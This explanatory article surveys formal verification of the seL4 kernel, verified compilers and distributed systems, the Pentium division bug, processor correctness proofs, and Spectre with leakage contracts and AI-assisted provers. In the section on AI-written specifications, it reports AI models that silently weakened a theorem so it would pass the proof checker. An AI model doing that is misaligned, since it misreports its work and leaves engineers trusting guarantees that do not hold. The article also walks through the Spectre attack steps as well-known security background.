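Software on an ordinary computer can meet its contract only if the operating system works correctly. A bank's program may be proved never to overdraw an account, but the proof no longer guarantees this if another program on the same machine can overwrite the balance. The kernel is supposed to prevent such interference, and seL4 was the first general-purpose kernel whose developers proved that its code meets a complete specification.

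A processor has a privileged mode, in which a program can change any part of memory and control every device. Only the kernel runs in this mode. Other programs must use system calls to ask it for memory, message delivery or processor time. Any fault in the kernel can therefore undermine the rest of the system, as Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) point out in *seL4*, the paper that announced the proof. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's designers, estimates in a later article, also called *seL4*, that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines.

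seL4 is a microkernel. Its designers moved device drivers, file systems and networking out of the kernel and into ordinary programs, which left roughly 10,000 lines. Those lines manage threads (programs, or parts of programs, that take turns on the processor), keep their memory separate, pass messages between them and look after capabilities. A capability is a token that gives its holder certain rights over one object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, and programs cannot forge it. In a cash machine, the program that draws the screen might hold a capability to send messages to the ledger program but none for the ledger's memory. A hacker who takes over the screen can then send strange messages but cannot rewrite a balance.

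According to Heiser, the carmaker NIO has shipped seL4 in electric cars since 2024. In 2021 DARPA, the US defence research agency, invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none succeeded.

### Four descriptions of one kernel

The contract for seL4 is a simpler program that the kernel refines. The step from this readable specification to fast C code was too large for a single proof, so the team put a detailed design in between. They later extended the chain of proofs to the compiled program.

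| Description | Size in 2009 | Rule for choosing the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | Take any thread that is ready to run, or idle |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | Search from the highest priority down, with equals taking turns |
| C code | 8,700 lines | The same search, with pointers and packed bits |
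| Compiled binary | Outside the 2009 proof | The same search, in machine instructions |

The right-hand column matters for the system call seL4_Yield, with which a program gives up the rest of its turn. The kernel then has to choose another thread. In the abstract specification of 2009, the rule for this choice takes only a few lines: collect all the threads that are ready, select any one of them and switch to it, or else switch to the idle thread, which does nothing. In symbols:

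next ∈ Ready ∪ {idle}

Suppose a car's computer has a brake thread with priority 200, a logging thread with priority 100 and a radio thread that is waiting for a message. The abstract specification allows the kernel to run the brake thread, run the logging thread or do nothing, but not to run the radio thread, so a kernel that never ran the brake thread would still comply. The executable specification selects the brake thread because its search starts at the highest priority. The C code also refines the executable specification, so the real kernel follows the priority rule even though the abstract specification doesn't state it. The abstract specification is deliberately vague so that the designers can change the scheduling method without rewriting it.

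In each refinement proof, a relation R links the states of two neighbouring descriptions. For example, the abstract specification records which capability derives from which as a tree, whereas the executable specification uses a doubly linked list, and R requires the list to encode the same tree. The team proved for every kind of step:

if R(σ, s) holds and the detailed kernel can move from s to s′, then the simpler one can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds

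The 2009 theorems establish that the executable specification refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the executable specification. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. Any Hoare triple proved about the abstract specification therefore holds for the C code as well.

The model includes the steps of user programs and lets them change the memory and registers they can access in any way, so the theorem holds even if those programs are buggy or malicious. Klein and colleagues also proved that every system call ends and returns to the program that made it. If the assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, and no malformed request can subvert it.

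### What the proof took

Most of the effort went into invariants, of which the team proved more than 150. Several of them together let the kernel reuse memory safely. Before it gives a block of memory a new purpose, the kernel has to be sure that nothing still refers to the old contents, and searching the whole memory each time would be slow. It checks instead whether the capability for the block has any descendants, meaning capabilities derived from it. In simplified form, this is why the check is enough:

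1. Every object that refers to other objects has a capability to it somewhere in memory.
2. Every capability to an object inside the block descends from the capability for the block.
3. So if the block's capability has no descendants, no object in the block refers to anything.
4. References can be followed both ways: if x refers to y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x. An object that refers to nothing therefore has nothing referring to it, and the kernel can reuse its memory.

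If any system call broke one of these conditions, the check would be unsafe, so the team had to prove that every call preserves all of them. As a result, a small change to the code can require a lot of proof work. When the developers added single-use capabilities for replying to a message, they changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year.

The first proof took about 20 person-years, according to Klein and colleagues. About 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the seL4 proof itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2. The proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and the kernel was 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, the proof covered 7,500 of those lines and left out the 1,200 that start the machine. That is about 27 lines of proof for each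 line verified. Heiser says the proofs now total well over a million lines. AI can now do some of this work. A system described by He (2026) proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4.

Verification also found 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to the 16 that students and developers had found by using the kernel before verification began in earnest. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the design. For instance, one interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code tested for zero. In slides from the year of the proof, Heiser (2009) lists about 150 further bugs in the design and about 150 in the specification, so roughly a third of all the bugs were in the contract. A refinement proof exposes such bugs because it fails wherever two descriptions disagree, and someone then has to work out which one is wrong.

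### Integrity and confidentiality

Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation, and uses simpler concepts, so people can reason about it. The team later proved that the specification has particular security properties.

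Integrity means that no program can change data without authorisation. Let s and s′ be the states before and after a step by program p, and s(x) the contents of memory location x:

s′(x) ≠ s(x) → p may write x

The capabilities that p holds determine what it may write.

Confidentiality is harder to prove, because blocking unauthorised reads is not enough to keep a secret, as *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) explains. Suppose a kernel served all programs from one pool of memory. A program that knows a PIN could reveal it digit by digit by using up the pool or leaving it free, and an accomplice would only have to keep asking for memory. seL4 has no such pool, since a program that wants something from the kernel must supply the memory out of its own share. To rule out all leaks of this sort at once, the theorem compares two runs. As *Closing the gap* (2013) describes it,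 one takes two starting states that are identical except for a secret of process A, and shows that process B cannot tell the resulting runs apart:

s and t differ only in A's secret → view_B(s) = view_B(t)

Here view_B(s) is everything B can observe in a run that starts from s. If view_B(s) is the same whether the PIN is 1234 or 9999, B learns nothing about the PIN.

Refinement does not automatically preserve confidentiality, because an implementation can leak a secret through choices the specification leaves open. A kernel that ran the logging thread whenever the PIN was even, and idled whenever it was odd, would obey the rule next ∈ Ready ∪ {idle} at every step and still reveal whether the PIN was even or odd.

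Both theorems are contracts with a precondition that the system's builder must meet. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity holds only if the builder does not give isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between security domains, the groups of threads among which the kernel divides processor time. The foundation, which oversees the kernel's development, also offers a verified program that sets up capabilities from a written plan when the machine starts.

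### What the proofs assume

The guarantees rest on a published list of assumptions. The table below follows seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, with the changes since 2009.

| Assumed correct | What could go wrong | Since 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | They turn correct C into wrong machine code | No longer assumed where the binary proof exists |
| Hand-written assembly, about 340 lines on Arm | The kernel restores the wrong register when it switches threads | Still assumed |
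| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | The kernel starts in a bad state | Still assumed, though the team verified the design of an earlier version |
| Caches and address translation | The processor uses outdated data | Still assumed |
| Hardware | The chip is faulty, or somebody tampers with it | Still assumed |
| Devices with direct memory access | A device overwrites the kernel | Still assumed |

The team removed the compiler, GCC, from the trusted base without verifying its hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Instead, they built tools to prove that the binary GCC produces for a particular kernel agrees with the formal version of the C code. This precaution is reasonable, since the July 2026 release of seL4 included a workaround for a version of GCC that mistranslated seL4_Yield on RISC-V processors. However, the approach adds new programs to the trusted base, including two automatic provers,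 Z3 and SONOLAR, which the foundation acknowledges offer less assurance than Isabelle.

The assumption about direct memory access is the one that builders of real systems are most likely to break. A network card can write incoming data to memory without going through the processor. If its driver gives it a wrong address, the card may overwrite the kernel without passing any of the kernel's checks. The seL4 Foundation therefore requires verified drivers for such devices if the proof is to carry over. Many chips have a unit that confines each device to its own part of memory, but the foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that none of the proofs covers this unit.

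### Leaks through timing

In the confidentiality theorem, view_B contains registers and memory but no clock. Heiser explains that the definition of a processor's instructions intentionally omits how long they take, so a proof built on it cannot rule out leaks through timing. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, traces the problem to the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and changes with every memory access.

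Suppose process A reads one of two memory locations, depending on a secret bit, and its read pushes some of process B's data out of the cache. When B runs, it times its own reads, and the slow one shows which location A used. The theorem still holds even though the secret has leaked, because every value B reads is the same in both cases. The verifiers knew about this model error from the start. The seL4 Foundation lists timing among the proof's assumptions and claims confidentiality only for the channels in the model.

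They are working on a remedy called time protection. The kernel clears or divides up the cache and similar parts of the processor between domains, so that one domain's activity cannot affect another's speed. This requires suitable processor instructions, which many chips lack. In a second paper, Sison (2026) describes how the researchers are building these hardware requirements into seL4's Isabelle proofs, so they can eventually prove time protection for any hardware that meets them. The work was unfinished in September 2026, when Sison presented the next steps in a talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*. Preventing leaks through speculative execution, in which a processor carries out instructions before determining whether they are needed, requires contracts on the processor itself.

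### Where the proofs stand

Each proof about seL4 applies to one configuration, a type of processor with particular settings. For 64-bit Intel processors, seL4 has a proof of functional correctness but none of integrity or confidentiality. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports two large advances in 2026, both by Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the original verification. One is the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, which completed the security proofs for that architecture. The other concerns limits on processor time.

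The standard contract does not state how much time a thread may use. A newer version of the kernel, for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, enforces time limits. A network driver might get 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves at least 80 per cent of the processor for steering and brakes. In March, Heiser expected this version to be verified in 2027, but Proofcraft has already finished the proof of functional correctness on RISC-V and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm.

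All of these proofs are for a single processor core, but most phones and laptops have several. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proofs of a multi-core version for completion in 2028.

### Faults found from outside

Compilers allow the most direct test of what verification achieves, because many of them do the same job. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compiled programs behave like their source code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Researchers tested CompCert with Csmith, which generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares how the compiled versions behave. If the behavior differs, at least one compiler is wrong. In a passage quoted by the seL4 Foundation, the researchers report errors in the middle stages of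 every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. After six years of processor time, the early-2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith had not found a case of wrong code.

The results for larger systems were worse. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found by reading and testing the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers work together, for example to store data. Some bugs crashed servers, some gave clients wrong results and some invalidated the proof's guarantees. The researchers spent more than eight months on the project and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, but found none there. These protocols were the main object of the proofs. According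 to a passage quoted by Faria (2017) in a mailing-list discussion, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, all of the bugs were where verified components meet other components: in the specification, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

Errors in unverified parts are the easiest to understand. They include the bugs in the shim layer and the tools, and several in seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a way to crash the kernel on Intel-type processors in an unverified configuration. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a worse flaw, also in an unverified configuration, that let an attacker run any code in kernel mode. The same release fixed a fault that did affect verified Arm configurations. The code that switches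 between threads, which the proofs assume is correct, failed to save and restore one register properly, so one thread could overwrite another's value.

An error in the model used for the proof caused the most serious fault in the verified configurations. A program holding a capability to a block of memory that no longer had an address could make the kernel clean the cache for that block. On 32-bit Arm processors, this crashed the kernel and the whole system. The kernel should have checked whether the block still had an address. But the proof assumes that cache operations do not affect the kernel's behavior, so the operation could not cause a crash in the model, and the code met its specification without the check. Every version before July 2026 had the flaw.

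The foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. It doesn't count the crash as one because it attributes the crash to the assumptions behind the proofs. This distinction doesn't help someone whose machine has crashed, but engineers can use it to narrow their search for the fault. For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover, and they thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems they fixed.

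Specification errors are harder to spot because the system works as specified. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give an example, which is whether a specification promises that a system will carry out each request at most once. Suppose a customer withdraws 80 and the network delivers the request twice. If the specification requires only that the bank carry out the requests it receives, a verified banking system will deduct 160.

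Fonseca and colleagues contrast the lack of protocol bugs with the many known ones in unverified systems. Jones (2017), in the same mailing-list discussion, objects that the comparison should be between the reliability each technique achieves for the same money. The seL4 team has only a rough answer. At the usual rate of $10,000 a line, conventional certification at a high security level would have cost $87 million, against about $6 million for their project. This estimate is a rule of thumb applied by the kernel's own developers, not a side-by-side trial of the two methods. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson's testing company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his result fits the pattern of the 2017 study, and most developers of verified systems now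 also test them.

### Specifications written by AI

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped verify seL4 and now run Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security. Inc. Russia, which reports the warning, adds that no verification system can yet replace human checking.

The roughly 150 bugs in seL4's specification came to light because people had written the specification and the design separately, and the two disagreed. If one AI model writes the specification, the code and the proof, it may build the same misunderstanding into all three, and the proof will still succeed.

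An AI model can also weaken the contract to make it easier to prove. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes models that silently did this to a theorem. In the car, a model that failed to prove "the ready thread with the highest priority runs next" might prove "some ready thread runs next" instead. The proof checker would accept the proof, and the brakes could wait while the computer wrote its log. A reader would notice the change if that line stood alone, but could easily miss it among the 4,900 lines of seL4's specification.

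Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is less worried. He agrees that defining the specification will become the main difficulty, but he thinks the risk of having AI translate between ordinary and formal language is manageable, and he notes that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) reports that in March Claude kept producing obvious invariants when asked for subtler properties such as liveness, but adds that newer models might soon do better.

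The seL4 developers still test code they have proved correct, because a failed test can reveal that the kernel meets a specification its designers did not intend.

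## Processors: contracts for correct results and for keeping secrets

The proofs about seL4 assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, which is not always true. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, noticed that three computers with Intel's new Pentium processor gave a wrong value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441, while an older machine gave the right one. The best-known example of the fault is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which a faulty Pentium calculates as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

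*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the Pentium's division fault to a lookup table in which five entries held 0 instead of 2. The Pentium divides much as people do on paper, one digit of the answer at a time, but it works in base 4 and uses the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It chooses each digit by looking up the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor in the table, which has 2,048 entries. A digit that is slightly too large does no harm, because a negative digit can follow it, just as 3 tens minus 1 make 29. This works as long as the remainder stays between −8/3 and 8/3 times the divisor. If the remainder is 2.5 times the divisor and the table supplies the digit 2, then 0.5 times the divisor is left, which the chip multiplies by 4 to get 2 times the divisor for the next step. If the table supplies 0 instead, the next step starts from 10 times the divisor, and no later digits can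 correct the error.

Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving out the five entries. The 2024 analysis, whose author read the pattern of transistors under a microscope, found 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect, and attributes all 16 to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table. The designers had put 0 in every entry they thought no division would use, and nobody writes a test for an entry they believe is unreachable. Random tests seldom caught the error, since only about one value in 9 billion caused it.

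Intel's own testers had found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected later chips. When the news came out, Intel offered replacements only to customers who could convince an engineer that they needed the accuracy. In December IBM stopped shipping computers with the Pentium. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

### Correct rounding

The Pentium had broken a published rule. Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so most quotients don't fit exactly. A 1985 standard, IEEE 754, requires the chip to return what one would get by working out the exact quotient and then rounding it once:

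result = round(x ÷ y)

With three decimal digits, for example, 2 ÷ 3 must give 0.667. A chip that returns 0.666 violates the standard, although it is off by less than a thousandth. The formula is a good specification because it doesn't mention tables or remainders, so it applies to any method of division. It is also short, and apart from special cases such as division by zero, it leaves little to get wrong.

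Testing cannot establish that a chip meets it, because two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs. A proof needs an invariant, and for the Pentium's method this is the limit on the remainder:

−8/3 × divisor ≤ remainder ≤ 8/3 × divisor

The proof shows that every table entry a division can reach supplies a digit that keeps the remainder within the limit. For the original table, it would have failed at the five incorrect entries.

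Chipmakers responded by using formal proof to check their designs. AMD, Intel's main competitor, had the logicians J Moore and Matt Kaufmann use the proof assistant ACL2 to prove that division on its K5 processor rounds correctly. Intel used formal verification to find about 100 logic bugs in the design of the Pentium 4, a chip with 42 million transistors.

### The instruction set as a contract

Division is one of hundreds of instructions in a processor's instruction set, which lists every instruction the processor offers and its effect on memory and on the registers (the processor's few internal storage places). The instruction set is the contract between the chip and every program. Compiler writers can rely on it without knowing how the chip works, and chip designers may change anything inside the chip as long as the listed effects stay the same.

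Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, treats the instruction set as a function. If s is the state of the registers and memory, next(s) is the state after one more instruction. The circuit moves in much smaller steps, one for each tick of its clock, and has several instructions under way at a time. It therefore makes sense to compare the two only when an instruction retires, meaning that its results become final. A circuit that starts in state s implements the instruction set correctly if

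1. the states at successive retirements agree with s, next(s), next(next(s)) and so on, and
2. the registers and memory do not change at any other time.

A small processor might take 32 clock ticks to divide 42 by 7. The registers visible to the program must keep their old values until the division retires, and then the destination register must hold 6. The definition of correctness does not include the number of ticks.

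A proof also needs a description of the instruction set in a formal language. Arm publishes one for its instruction set, while Intel and AMD describe theirs in prose and pseudocode. The official reference for RISC-V, which anyone may use freely, is a model written in Sail, a language designed for describing instruction sets.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025), Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues checked CHERIoT-Ibex, a small RISC-V processor from Microsoft, against a Sail model. The processor replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities, like those of seL4 but built into the hardware. Each capability records which memory its holder may use, and a program can derive narrower capabilities from it but never wider ones. They wrote a compiler to translate the Sail model into a form the checking software accepts, because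 an earlier team that translated by hand had not had time to cover any of the more than a dozen ways an instruction can fail. They then proved that the processor sends exactly the memory requests the model prescribes, for every program and however long it runs. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) contrasts this with the more common bounded proof, which covers only a limited number of steps.

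The work revealed around 30 bugs, four of which let a program widen its own permissions. One was in the check that a memory access stays below the capability's upper limit. The chip subtracted the size of the access from the limit. For a limit of 0 and an access of 4 bytes, this gives −4, which wraps round to 4,294,967,292 in 32-bit arithmetic, so nearly every address passed. In another, the chip correctly rejected an illegal load instruction but sent the request to memory anyway. If the reply arrived late enough, the chip could mix it into the result of a later instruction. Ploix and colleagues think ordinary tests would have caught some of the bugs, since the design was young, but probably not those that depend on several instructions interacting.

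The researchers also checked the plain Ibex processor, which engineers had already tested extensively, and found a fault in how it updates its memory protection. Both proofs leave out debugging mode and errors on the memory connection. The researchers did not attempt conclusive proofs for the multiplication and division instructions, which usually need other tools.

### Spectre

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that reads secrets from processors even when all their results are correct. It affected all modern general-purpose processors and exploits two techniques they use to save time. One is the cache, which keeps copies of recently used memory in blocks of, say, 64 bytes. Reading from the cache takes a few clock ticks, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. The other is speculation. When a program reaches a test whose outcome isn't known yet, the processor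 predicts the outcome and carries on, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong.

Consider a program that checks an index y before it reads from an array A, and then uses the value it found to choose a place in a second array, B:

if y < size then x := A[y]; read B[64 × x]

Let A have four entries, numbered 0 to 3, and let the memory just beyond it hold somebody else's secret. The attacker may choose y and proceeds as follows:

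1. The attacker runs the code many times with a permitted y, so that the processor comes to predict that the test succeeds.
2. The attacker clears the cache of B and of the variable "size", then runs the code with y = 6.
3. The processor has to fetch "size" from main memory. Meanwhile it follows its prediction, reads A[6], which holds the secret value 1, and then reads B[64].
4. The value of "size" arrives, and the test fails. The processor discards x and continues as if it had never read anything. The block that contains B[64] stays in the cache.
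5. The attacker times a read of B[0], B[64], B[128] and so on. Only B[64] is fast, so the secret is 1.

At each retirement the registers and memory are exactly as the instruction set requires, so a proof like the one Ploix and colleagues completed would succeed on a chip with this weakness. They acknowledge this, and another team found a way to extract a little information from CHERIoT-Ibex, the chip in their own example, by timing it. Instruction sets leave out timing, which also limits the confidentiality proof of seL4. The omission lets designers make chips faster without breaking old programs, but users had taken "the program never reads beyond the array" to mean that nobody could learn what was there.

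Hardware alone cannot prevent every leak. Reineke gives the example of a program that waits 1 second if a secret bit is set and 100 seconds if it is not, which would leak the bit on any reasonable processor. Programmers cannot prevent every leak alone either, because chip makers don't publish enough detail about how their processors work internally and may change the design in the next model. Chip makers and programmers therefore need to agree on who prevents which leak.

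### A contract for leaks

Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, proposed a form for this agreement. A leakage contract is a function that takes a program p and a starting state s, and returns the list of observations that the run may reveal. Call this list leak(p, s), and let view(p, s) be everything an attacker can observe when the real chip runs p from s. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program p and any two starting states s and t,

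leak(p, s) = leak(p, t) → view(p, s) = view(p, t)

Two runs that look alike under the contract must also look alike to the attacker. Both runs start with the caches and predictors in the same state, since otherwise the attacker could tell them apart for reasons unrelated to the program's data.

Suppose the small processor that divides 42 by 7 in 32 ticks takes a shortcut when the divisor is 0 or 1 and finishes in a single tick. If the contract reveals nothing about divisions, the chip violates it, because dividing by 1 and dividing by 7 look alike under the contract but take different times. If the contract reveals the divisor, the chip satisfies it, and programmers know that they must not divide by a secret. Reineke points out that the contract could instead reveal only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. A programmer could then safely divide by a secret number between 2 and 9.

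Programmers must ensure that leak(p, s) = leak(p, t) whenever s and t differ only in secret data. Together with the chip's guarantee, this gives view(p, s) = view(p, t), so the attacker learns nothing about the secret. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) states this in assume-guarantee form, where the hardware must not leak if the software meets its constraint.

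Suppose the array program starts with y = 6 in two states that differ only in A[6], which holds 0 in one and 1 in the other. The contract without speculation reveals the instructions the program runs and the addresses it uses when it runs strictly in order. The contract with speculation also reveals the instructions and addresses on the wrong path after each test, for a limited number of steps.

| | A[6] holds 0 | A[6] holds 1 |
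|---|---|---|
| Contract without speculation | Skip to the end | Skip to the end |
| Contract with speculation | Read A[6], read B[0], go back, skip to the end | Read A[6], read B[64], go back, skip to the end |
| Attacker's view of a speculating chip | B[0] is in the cache | B[64] is in the cache |

Under the contract without speculation, the two runs produce the same observations but the attacker can distinguish them, so the chip violates the contract. Under the contract with speculation, the observations differ, so the condition holds and the programmer is responsible for the leak. The programmer can fix it by putting a speculation barrier, an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead, between the test and the first read. The wrong path then ends before it reaches A[6], the two lists of observations are equal, and any chip that satisfies the contract must keep the secret.

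Programmers who write cryptographic software had long relied on the contract without speculation, though they mostly left it unwritten. Their rules forbade branching on a secret, using one as an address, or passing one to an instruction whose duration depends on its data. Spectre showed that the chips they were using did not satisfy that contract.

Guarnieri and colleagues also defined a contract for sandboxes, such as a browser running code from an unknown website. The contract allows the chip to leak any value that the program loads in normal execution, but not data that the processor reaches only on a wrong path. Several proposed hardware defences give this protection, so a sandbox on such a chip needs its usual bounds checks but no barriers. The same defences do not make cryptographic programs safe, because such a program loads its key in normal execution and may then leak it on a wrong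 path. Before these contracts, designers could measure how much each defence slowed the chip down but had no common way to compare what it protected. Choosing a contract still takes judgement, because a bad one is easy to satisfy; every chip meets a contract that allows it to leak the entire state of the machine.

### Testing commercial processors

Intel and AMD do not publish their circuit designs, so outsiders can only test the finished chips. *Revizor* (2021) describes a tool that tests them by generating short random programs and many inputs for each. The tool uses a software model of the instruction set to work out what each run may reveal under the contract. It then runs the programs on the real chip and records which parts of the cache they touch. If two inputs to the same program should be indistinguishable under the contract but leave different traces in the cache, the chip has violated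 the contract.

The researchers tested two Intel processors, a Core i7-6700 and a Core i7-9700, for up to 24 hours per combination of contract and instructions. With only arithmetic instructions, Revizor found no violations. When they added memory access and branches, it rediscovered the Spectre leak described above in just under five minutes on average. It took 73 minutes to find a variant in which a read runs before an earlier write to the same address and gets the old value. On the newer chip, which had a hardware fix for another leak, it found a known flaw in that fix in less than eight minutes.

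Revizor also found two new leaks, both of which involve division. If a division on the wrong path is quick, the processor has time to do the memory read that depends on it. If the division is slow, the processor detects its mistake first and the read never happens. The cache therefore reveals how long the division took, and so something about the numbers, even where the contract already allowed the chip to reveal addresses on the wrong path. Existing defences prevent both leaks. A more worrying result for designers is that, on the newer processor, Revizor found a case where a write left a trace in the cache before it retired. Several proposed defences assume that this does not happen.

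A day of testing without violations is much weaker evidence than a proof. Revizor found a violation in one combination that had previously passed, during a later evaluation of the researchers' experiments. The tool also monitors only one level of cache. Its results are still the best evidence available for closed designs, and Reineke reports that improved versions have since found more previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

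Arm and Intel now provide a mode that guarantees certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V has an equivalent extension. None of these guarantees rules out timing differences caused by speculation, and how to state the guarantees precisely as leakage contracts remains an open question.

### Proving that a design keeps secrets

When the circuit design is public, a proof is possible. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023) introduced a tool called LeaVe, which works on two copies of the same processor side by side:

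1. The copies start with the same caches and internal registers but may hold different data. If one retires an instruction before the other, it waits.
2. LeaVe assumes that the two copies reveal the same observations under the contract.
3. For every register and wire in the circuit, it guesses that the two copies always carry the same value there. A solver searches for counterexamples, and LeaVe throws out each guess that fails until the remaining ones hold from one tick to the next.
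4. It checks whether the surviving guesses imply that both copies retire their instructions at the same ticks.

If they do, an attacker who sees when instructions retire learns no more than the contract allows. The guesses that remain form the invariant. Unusually, software finds most of it without human help, though the researchers had to add a few guesses by hand.

Researchers have used LeaVe to prove contracts for the open RISC-V designs DarkRISCV, Sodor (a teaching processor) and Ibex. The DarkRISCV contract reveals only the sequence of instructions, so the data they process never affect their timing. Ibex has several versions, including one with a multiplier that takes longer for some numbers than for others. For each version, the researchers looked for the least revealing contract that the design satisfies.

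These proofs assume that no interrupts or exceptions occur and that debugging mode is off. They also assume that the circuit works correctly in certain respects. This last assumption is less of a gap than it seems, because Reineke presents a theorem showing that one can prove correct results and limited leakage separately and then combine the proofs. Ibex now has proofs of both kinds, but they cover versions with different pipelines, and the proof of correct results leaves out multiplication and division, whose timing matters most here.

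Somebody also has to write the contract, which is hard when nobody knows everything a chip leaks. *Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors* (2024) generates contracts from tests, which revealed undocumented leaks in Ibex and a larger processor, CVA6. Such a contract may omit a leak that no test triggered, so *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) adds a LeaVe proof that the contract omits no leak. The tool assembles the contract from small building blocks, such as "reveals whether this register is 0", which people still have to think of.

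All of these processors are small. Reineke says that current methods do not scale to complex commercial designs and suggests that designers may have to plan for the contract from the start instead of verifying a finished chip.

### AI provers for chip designs

AI models now write circuit designs as well as programs, which makes checking more urgent. According to *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026), 44.2 per cent of the AI-written designs that passed every test in one standard collection failed formal verification. The paper's system turns the written requirements into a formal contract before it produces a circuit. A separate step assesses whether the contract matches the original wording.

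Other groups are bringing chip design into Lean. *CktFormalizer* (2026) has AI agents write circuits in a language embedded in Lean, so that Lean's kernel can check proofs about them. *Rtl2lean* (2026) translates existing designs and uses a language model to supply the intermediate lemmas. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that on 27 October 2026 the start-up Harmonic extended its mathematical prover, Aristotle, to programs in C and circuits in Verilog, a common design language. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle*, a compiler that uses no AI translates the design into Lean, then AI searches for a proof and Lean checks it. The tool reports each property as proved, refuted with a counterexample, or unresolved. Engineers can also describe a property in plain English and let the AI write the theorem, but they then need to read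 the theorem before relying on the proof.

Harmonic advertises that Aristotle found bugs 110,000 clock ticks into the operation of a circuit by the chip company Tensordyne, far later than most bounded checks can examine. Inc. Russia reports that chipmakers including Nvidia are testing the product. Nvidia's investment arm has invested in Harmonic.

The most detailed account of such work is *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (Lee and Kang, 2026). Lee and Kang designed a processor with any number of cores, each of which may execute instructions out of program order, and proved it correct against a RISC-V model. The contract allows some surprising results. Suppose x and y are both 0, and one core writes 1 to x and then 1 to y while another reads y and then x. The second core may find y = 1 and x = 0, because either core may have swapped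 its two steps. But if a core reads the same location twice, it must never get the new value first and the old one afterwards, and the proof has to show that the hardware catches every such case.

Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof in Rocq. The researchers designed the hardware, the specifications and the initial invariants, and the agents needed their approval to change the hardware or the specifications. One agent discovered that an intermediate specification allowed behaviour that the next, simpler one forbids, and proposed the right correction. In another case, an agent extended the RISC-V model with instructions that read and change memory in a single step, but its draft wrongly required their results to appear later than the hardware sometimes delivers them. The researchers had to point the agent to a better rule.

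The design still lacks several features of commercial processors, such as starting more than one instruction per tick, and Lee and Kang replaced the caches with a simple model of memory. Their theorem covers only results, so a chip that satisfies it could still be vulnerable to Spectre.

### From the design to the chip

All these proofs are about a text that describes a circuit. Software turns the text into a network of logic gates and arranges them on the chip, which a factory then produces. Engineers can prove that the gates match the text, but not that a manufactured chip does. Even if the design is correct, a speck of dust during manufacture could break a wire so that one entry in a division table always reads 0, and the chip would then make division errors like the Pentium's. Manufacturers therefore run test patterns through each chip before they sell it. Wear or a stray particle of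 radiation can still change a bit later. In Inc. Russia's report, Will Wilson of Antithesis says that a mathematical proof does not protect against hardware failure.

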